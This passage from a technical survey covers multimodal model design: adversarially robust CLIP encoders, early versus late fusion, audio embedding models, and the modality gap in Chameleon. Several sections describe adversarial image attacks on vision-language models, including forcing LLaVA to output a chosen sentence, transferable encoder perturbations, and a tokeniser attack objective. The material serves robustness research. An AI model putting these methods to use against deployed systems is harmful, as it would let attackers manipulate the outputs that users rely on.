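| Newly collected photographs (ImageNet-V2) | 69.8% | 67.3% | 62.2% | 66.7% |
| Photographs that are hard for networks (ImageNet-A) | 70.8% | 40.6% | 23.7% | 46.1% |
| Drawings, toys and other renditions (ImageNet-R) | 87.8% | 85.5% | 80.2% | 91.3% |
| Sketches | 59.6% | 59.7% | 56.7% | 68.3% |
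| Objects in unusual positions (ObjectNet) | 68.9% | 53.4% | 43.9% | 63.3% |

Robust CLIP trained at 4/255 lost less than 5 points on ImageNet but 47 on the hard photographs and 25 on objects in unusual positions. An audit from 2026 found that robust CLIP did worse than ordinary CLIP on most natural variations. A model that resists tiny computed changes to an image therefore may not resist changes caused by the camera or the surroundings. The ΔCLIP paper suggests that Robust CLIP may have adapted too closely to ImageNet, the only collection used in its adversarial training.

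ΔCLIP also lags behind OpenAI's CLIP on the hard photographs, but its training data may be responsible. An open copy of CLIP, trained on other web data without perturbations, scored 46.5% on them, almost the same as ΔCLIP. On satellite images, however, ΔCLIP scored only 37.8%, while the open copy and OpenAI's model both scored about 62%. Under attack, ΔCLIP's score on these images fell to 5.0%, despite its pretraining on a billion pairs.

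Robust CLIP also made LLaVA worse at reading. LLaVA's accuracy on questions about text in photographs fell from 37.0% to 26.2%. An encoder trained to resist attacks that change fine detail may learn to ignore that detail, which it needs to read small letters. ΔCLIP avoided this loss and scored 42.7%, perhaps partly because it takes larger images.

Robustness at a small bound is also weak evidence of robustness to larger changes. When attackers with full access tried to make LLaVA write an exact sentence, they always succeeded when it used ordinary CLIP and never when it used Robust CLIP at 4/255. At 16/255, the bound used in the attacks on commercial models, they succeeded with Robust CLIP in 65% of 60 attempts, but only twice with the doubly trained LLaVA. None of these bounds covers a sticky note with a misleading word on it, which changes a few pixels by a large amount.

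Robust encoders may also help attackers. VEAttack, which attacks only the image encoder, reports that perturbations made on robust encoders transfer more widely than those made on ordinary ones. This is probably because many patterns that affect only one network don't affect a robust encoder, so a successful perturbation has to change features that other encoders also use. In examples from *Double Visual Defense*, strong perturbations made on the doubly trained LLaVA began to show recognisable parts of the sentence the attacker wanted the model to write. Publishing a robust encoder could therefore protect the products that adopt it but give attackers a better tool against others.

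## One network for every modality (2024 to 2026)

Robust training changes an encoder but keeps the joint between the encoder and the language model. Early fusion removes this joint by processing text and images together in one network from the first layer, so no language model has to learn to use the output of a separately trained encoder. Meta's Chameleon, released in 2024, is a well-known open example.

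### Patches and discrete tokens

The simplest way to put an image into such a network is to treat its patches almost like words. In *Scaling Laws for Native Multimodal Models*, Shukor, Fini and colleagues (2025) cut a 224-pixel image into 256 patches of 14 by 14 pixels. One trained matrix turns each patch's 588 numbers into a vector as wide as a word embedding. Even their narrowest early-fusion network uses vectors of 800 numbers, so the matrix doesn't have to lose any information. The 256 vectors then join the text's vectors in one sequence, and the same transformer layers process them all. LLaVA-1.5 also starts from 14-pixel patches, but they pass through CLIP's 24 layers before reaching the language model.

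These models can take in images but can't produce them, because their output is always a choice from a fixed vocabulary of text tokens. Chameleon gets around this by turning images into discrete tokens as well. An *image tokeniser*, a network trained beforehand to compress pictures and rebuild them, does the conversion. Its encoder turns the picture into vectors $h_1,\dots,h_T$ and then replaces each one with the nearest entry $e_k$ in a learned list called the *codebook*:

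$$q_i=\arg\min_k\|h_i-e_k\|$$

The image becomes a row of entry numbers, such as 517, 22, 4031. The transformer looks up a vector for each number, as it does for a word, and learns to predict the next token, whether text or image. The tokeniser's decoder turns predicted image tokens back into pixels.

Chameleon therefore still has a separately trained image encoder inside its tokeniser. If two different patches of fur get the same codebook entries, no later layer can distinguish them.

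### Early and late fusion compared

Shukor and colleagues trained 457 models with about 0.3 to 4 billion parameters to find out whether late fusion is better in itself or only benefits from encoders that someone has already trained. In the main comparison they trained everything from scratch, including the image encoders of the late-fusion models. The data consisted of 45% captioned images, 45% web documents that mix text and pictures, and 10% plain text. They measured the loss on material held back from training and fitted it with

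$$L=E+\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

where *N* is the number of parameters, *D* the number of training tokens and *E* the lowest loss that any model could reach on this data.

With the best choice of *N* and *D* for each amount of computation *C*, the loss fell in proportion to $C^{-0.049}$ for both designs, so ten times as much computation lowers the loss by about 11%. With that increase, the best early-fusion model becomes 3.4 times as large and the best late-fusion model 4.3 times as large, and both should be trained on about three times as many tokens. An early-fusion model can therefore be smaller for the same loss, so it takes less computation to run. Early fusion also trained faster and needed less memory.

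Among small models, early fusion had a slightly lower loss. The difference shrank as model size increased and widened when the training data contained more text and mixed documents. Shukor and colleagues also fine-tuned models with about 1.5 billion parameters on LLaVA's training data and tested them on questions about pictures.

| Design | Average of five tests | VQAv2 | Text in photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
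| Late fusion | 46.8% | 69.4% | 25.8% |
| Early fusion | 47.6% | 69.3% | 28.1% |
| Early fusion with experts | 48.2% | 69.8% | 30.0% |

An average difference of 0.8 points between single models is too small to support a firm conclusion. The larger gain on reading text would make sense if a separate encoder loses fine detail, but the experiment didn't test that explanation.

The last row refers to a *mixture of experts*, in which each layer has several alternative sub-networks and a trained router sends each token to one of them. Although the router received no labels showing which tokens came from images, many experts came to handle mostly image tokens or mostly text tokens, especially in the first and last layers. When Shukor and colleagues instead assigned experts to modalities by a fixed rule, the models did worse. Some separation seems to help, as long as the network can learn how much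 to use.

The comparison changes when models start from pretrained parts. Shukor and colleagues started some early-fusion models from a language model trained on more than 2 trillion tokens. Models trained from scratch caught up with these on captions after fewer than 100 billion multimodal tokens, but might need up to a trillion to catch up on plain text and mixed documents. They then started the late-fusion models from both the language model and a pretrained CLIP encoder. Early-fusion models that started from only the language model could still match these on text and mixed documents after longer training, but catching up on captions was harder.

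Training could also easily erase the advantage of starting from CLIP. In late-fusion models with a pretrained encoder, average accuracy after fine-tuning was 54.1% when the encoder was frozen, 53.8% when its learning rate was a hundredth of the rest of the model's, and 43.5% when the rates were the same. So training the encoder with the rest of the model, as Alibaba did for Qwen3-VL, isn't necessarily harmful, but changing it quickly can be.

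These results explain why late fusion remains common even though it has no inherent advantage. A developer who can download a good encoder for free has little reason to train on a trillion tokens to replace it. The evidence comes from small models, though. Shukor and colleagues checked their formula on a model with 8 billion parameters and left open whether it holds for much larger ones.

### Two ways to add sound to an embedding model

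Embedding models for search can also be trained jointly or built from ready-made parts. *ImageBind* put six modalities in one space by training new encoders to match a frozen one. Two systems from 2026 start from much larger networks and handle sound in opposite ways.

*Ovis-Embedding* (2026), from Alibaba, describes a family of embedding models. The "Omni" version starts from Qwen2.5-Omni-3B, a model already trained on text, images, video and sound together. Alibaba removed the part that generates speech, took the final layer's 2,048-number vector at the last token as the embedding of the whole input, and then trained the network contrastively for search. A technician could therefore combine a recording of a faulty machine and a written description into one search vector.

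When a training batch mixes modalities, a model that has to find a matching video can reject every text and photograph regardless of content. After the first stage, Alibaba prevented this shortcut by drawing each small batch from a single dataset, so that the wrong answers had the same form as the right one.

Tonmoy, Hoque and colleagues (2026), in *Fusion Embedding*, added audio to an existing embedding network without retraining it. They froze the network, Qwen3-VL-Embedding-2B, which embeds text, images and video, along with an audio encoder from Qwen2.5-Omni-7B. Between the two they trained a connector with 16.4 million parameters. Like Flamingo's resampler, it reduces each input to 64 vectors, which the embedding network receives as soft tokens. Training on 484,000 captioned recordings took about five hours on one graphics processor.

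The main benefit is that stored vectors remain usable. Someone who has indexed ten million photographs with the original model can add sound to the index without re-encoding them, because the vectors for text, images and video stay bit-for-bit identical. Ovis-Embedding changes the whole network, so it needs a new index.

Because their text vectors are identical, Fusion Embedding has the same text scores as Qwen3-VL-Embedding-2B, which allows a comparison with Ovis that neither paper makes. On a set of 53 text-search tasks, the *Ovis-Embedding* paper reports 47.2 for its Omni model and 39.2 for Qwen3-VL-Embedding-2B. On a second benchmark, for specialised fields such as law and finance, the scores are 67.4 and 61.5. But the Ovis model is larger, and its training included data chosen to resemble the second benchmark, so its lead can't be credited to its multimodal starting point alone.

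### Results by modality

The next table gives Ovis-Embedding's scores on MMEB-v3, a benchmark of 190 tasks. These scores are the percentage of queries for which the right item came first. The last row, from *Syn-Omni* (Oh, Wu and colleagues, 2026), is an average over a different and broader mix of tasks for a model built on Qwen2.5-Omni-7B.

| Model and task | Images | Video | Sound |
|---|---|---|---|
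| Ovis-Embedding, classification | 76.8 | 80.3 | 73.3 |
| Ovis-Embedding, retrieval | 72.9 | 52.1 | 30.7 |
| Syn-Omni, all tasks | 71.7 | 41.4 | 48.7 |

Ovis-Embedding labels sounds almost as reliably as pictures, but it finds the right match for a recording or description less than a third of the time. Its score of 30.7 was still the best of the five models compared, and the next best scored 26.4. ImageBind also handled labels much better than whole captions. The sound searches may be harder than the image searches, since the two use different collections. On another audio benchmark, Ovis-Embedding's retrieval score was 61.4. In Oh and colleagues' tests, video was the weakest modality, perhaps partly because their model received only eight frames of each clip. Images score higher than sound in every row, but the gap varies by test.

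Tonmoy and colleagues compared several models on 696 video clips, each with its sound, one frame and a caption. The table shows how often the right item was among the first ten results in each direction of search. Random guessing would succeed 1.4% of the time.

| Model | Sound and image | Sound and text | Text and image |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageBind | 71.8% / 72.0% | 40.4% / 34.8% | 24.3% / 28.2% |
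| Gemini Embedding 2 | 31.2% / 31.6% | 37.9% / 37.4% | 27.3% / 36.6% |
| Fusion Embedding, connector only | 41.8% / 44.0% | 58.8% / 63.1% | 33.1% / 31.9% |
| Fusion Embedding, second version | 39.2% / 43.0% | 66.5% / 68.1% | 33.1% / 31.9% |

ImageBind learned from sounds paired with images, and Fusion Embedding from sounds paired with text. Each does best on the kind of pair it trained on. Fusion Embedding never trained on a sound together with a picture, yet it finds the right frame about 30 times as often as chance. This is emergent cross-modal alignment, as in ImageBind, but the modality paired with the others is text instead of images. Gemini Embedding 2, a commercial model from Google, scores surprisingly low on sound, but the makers of a rival system ran that test, using one small collection with machine-written captions.

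Fusion Embedding is still well behind specialists. On AudioCaps, a standard collection of captioned recordings, its first version put a correct caption among the first ten for 74.1% of recordings after some extra training on that collection. The best specialised system has a reported score of 93.3%, but it handles only sound and text. Part of the gap may come from how each group runs the test. LAION-CLAP, an older specialist, has a published score of 90.7%, but the version its makers released scored only 68.4% when Tonmoy and colleagues tested it.

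They also tried to find out what limited the model's performance. A wider connector fitted the training data better but did worse on new recordings. Results on AudioCaps got worse when they rewrote the captions more cleanly, and also when they replaced the audio encoder with one that ranks higher in other comparisons, although the replacement was much smaller. They concluded that the frozen network itself was poor at processing sound. For the second version, they gave each of its 28 layers small trained modules that run only when the input contains sound. The share of captions for which the right recording appeared in the first ten results rose from 74.6% to 77.5%, while results for matching recordings to captions hardly changed. That fits their conclusion, but the gain is too small to show that they had found the main obstacle.

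### Images and text inside Chameleon

The modality gap can be larger in a network that processes both modalities from the start than in one with a separate image encoder, which is not what we would expect if separate encoders caused the gap. Serra, Ortu and colleagues (2024), in *The Narrow Gate*, gave six models 10,000 captioned photographs and compared the vectors at image and text positions after every layer. In Chameleon, the typical cosine similarity between the two stayed below 0.10 in every layer. In Emu3, another model trained from scratch on discrete image tokens, it started at about 0.2 and fell to 0. In a recent version of LLaVA, which has a separate encoder, it rose from 0.2 to 0.5.

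Sorting the vectors into clusters gave the same picture. Every cluster in Chameleon and Emu3 contained vectors from only one modality, whereas many of LLaVA's late clusters contained both. (These measurements concern vectors inside a language model, so the numbers can't be set beside CLIP's gap of 0.82.)

Neither discrete image tokens nor the ability to generate pictures is enough to explain why image and text vectors stay separate in Chameleon and Emu3. VILA-U has both features, yet its image and text vectors mix in the late layers, as LLaVA's do. Unlike Chameleon and Emu3, VILA-U started from a pretrained language model and an image encoder related to CLIP. These parts had already learned to represent meanings in a form that text could use, which may be why the modalities mix more easily. This explanation is plausible but unproven, since the comparison includes only two models trained from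 scratch.

Chameleon can still answer questions about pictures, so information must pass from the image tokens to the text. Serra and colleagues found that most of it passes through a single position, the end-of-image marker. This marker collects information from the image tokens, and the text that follows attends to it. When the researchers blocked text from attending to the marker, performance fell sharply on captioning, question answering and classification. Captioning suffered more than when they blocked attention to all the image tokens. Replacing the marker's vector with the one from another picture changed the model's output.

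Chameleon therefore has a joint, though nobody designed it. Most of the information about a picture that reaches the text has to fit into one vector at each layer, much as it would with a pooled embedding. In LLaVA and the other models that started from pretrained parts, the information passed through many image tokens, and blocking the marker had little effect. Serra and colleagues also describe a way to fine-tune models like Chameleon so that they use more of the image tokens.

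The same experiments show that attention can be a poor guide to where a model holds information about an image. In Chameleon's middle and late layers, the last image token received between 66% and 86% of the attention from text to the image, but its vector contained almost nothing about what the picture showed.

Joint training doesn't erase the differences between modalities in embedding models either. When Alibaba ran a preliminary test on shortening Ovis-Embedding's vectors, it found that only the first few main directions of variation agreed across modalities, and the rest quickly diverged. Oh and colleagues gave each modality some trained parameters of its own alongside the shared ones, which slightly raised the average score over four kinds of input, from 47.7 to 49.4 for their smaller model and from 50.7 to 51.6 for the larger.

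Some apparent crowding comes from how people use a model. The average similarity between unrelated captions in Fusion Embedding's frozen network was 0.95 when the captions were entered bare, but about 0.6 when they were in the chat format that the network had been trained on. Bare captions also made search less accurate. One version of the connector, trained with the chat format, put a correct caption in the first ten for 62.6% of recordings when the captions were in that format and only 37.0% when they were bare.

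### Perturbations and discrete tokens

Replacing each vector with the nearest codebook entry is an unreliable defence against small perturbations, because it removes some and enlarges others. Suppose the codebook has the entries (0, 0) and (1, 0). A perturbation that moves a vector from (0.1, 0) to (0.3, 0) has no effect, since both become (0, 0). But one that moves a vector from (0.49, 0) to (0.51, 0) changes the token, so a shift of 0.02 becomes a shift of 1. An attacker who can adjust every pixel can push many vectors across the boundaries between entries.

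Turning images into discrete tokens did not by itself stop image-borne attacks on Chameleon. Bhagwatkar, Rish and colleagues (2026), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Discrete Image Tokenizers*, measured the weakness in other models. Their attack ignores the codebook and moves the vectors that come before it as far as possible from where they were:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\ \sum_{i=1}^{T}\|h_i(x+\delta)-h_i(x)\|^2$$

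This needs access only to the tokeniser. With a different objective, matching the tokens of a chosen picture, the same method could make a multimodal language model caption that picture without direct access to the language model.

They also tested FuseLIP, an early-fusion embedding model that feeds discrete image tokens and text into one network. These tests used stronger attacks on the whole model. The table gives average accuracy on two image classification datasets and two search tasks that combine images with text.

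| Tokeniser in FuseLIP | Clean | 2/255 | 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 77.3% | 4.0% | 0.6% |
| Robust, trained at 4/255 | 74.6% | 52.1% | 27.0% |
| Robust, trained at 16/255 | 63.5% | 52.6% | 40.6% |

The ordinary tokeniser gave almost no protection. A classifier built on UniTok, another tokeniser, did even worse, falling from 84.1% to 0% at 2/255, as ordinary CLIP does on ImageNet. To make the tokeniser robust, Bhagwatkar and colleagues applied Robust CLIP's objective to the vectors before the codebook. They trained only the tokeniser's encoder, so the rest of FuseLIP could stay unchanged. As with CLIP, accuracy on clean images fell further as robustness increased.

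The evidence on refusals is less direct. The contrast between text and image refusal neurons also appeared in four models described as multimodal from the start, but such a model can still have a separate image encoder.

### What "omni" and "native" mean

The model in the *Ovis-Embedding* paper builds on Qwen2.5-Omni, which has one encoder for images and video and another for sound. Only the encoders' outputs enter the shared transformer, yet the paper presents its model as an alternative to assembling "separate modality towers". Syn-Omni has the same structure, as does the system that Wang, Tateishi and colleagues (2026) describe in *Omni-Interactive Universal Embedder*, which adds networks for picking out a region of a picture or a stretch of sound. "Omni" in these names refers to the inputs a model accepts, not to whether it has separate encoders.

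The term "native" is no clearer. Shukor and colleagues use it for models trained from scratch on all modalities, and note that most such models still use late fusion. Serra and colleagues also require that the model can generate images. Alibaba applies the term to Qwen2.5-Omni, even though it has separate encoders.

This matters most for commercial models, because outsiders can't inspect them. Google's Gemini Embedding 2 accepts text, images, video, sound and documents. Tonmoy and colleagues describe it as natively multimodal, but report that Google has disclosed neither its size nor how it was trained. An attacker hoping to transfer a perturbation would most want to know whether the model contains an image encoder related to a public one, but can't tell from the label alone. Alibaba's open models are easier to assess. Fusion Embedding's audio encoder, for instance, comes from Qwen2.5-Omni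 and descends from Whisper, so its users can test it for weaknesses found in Whisper.
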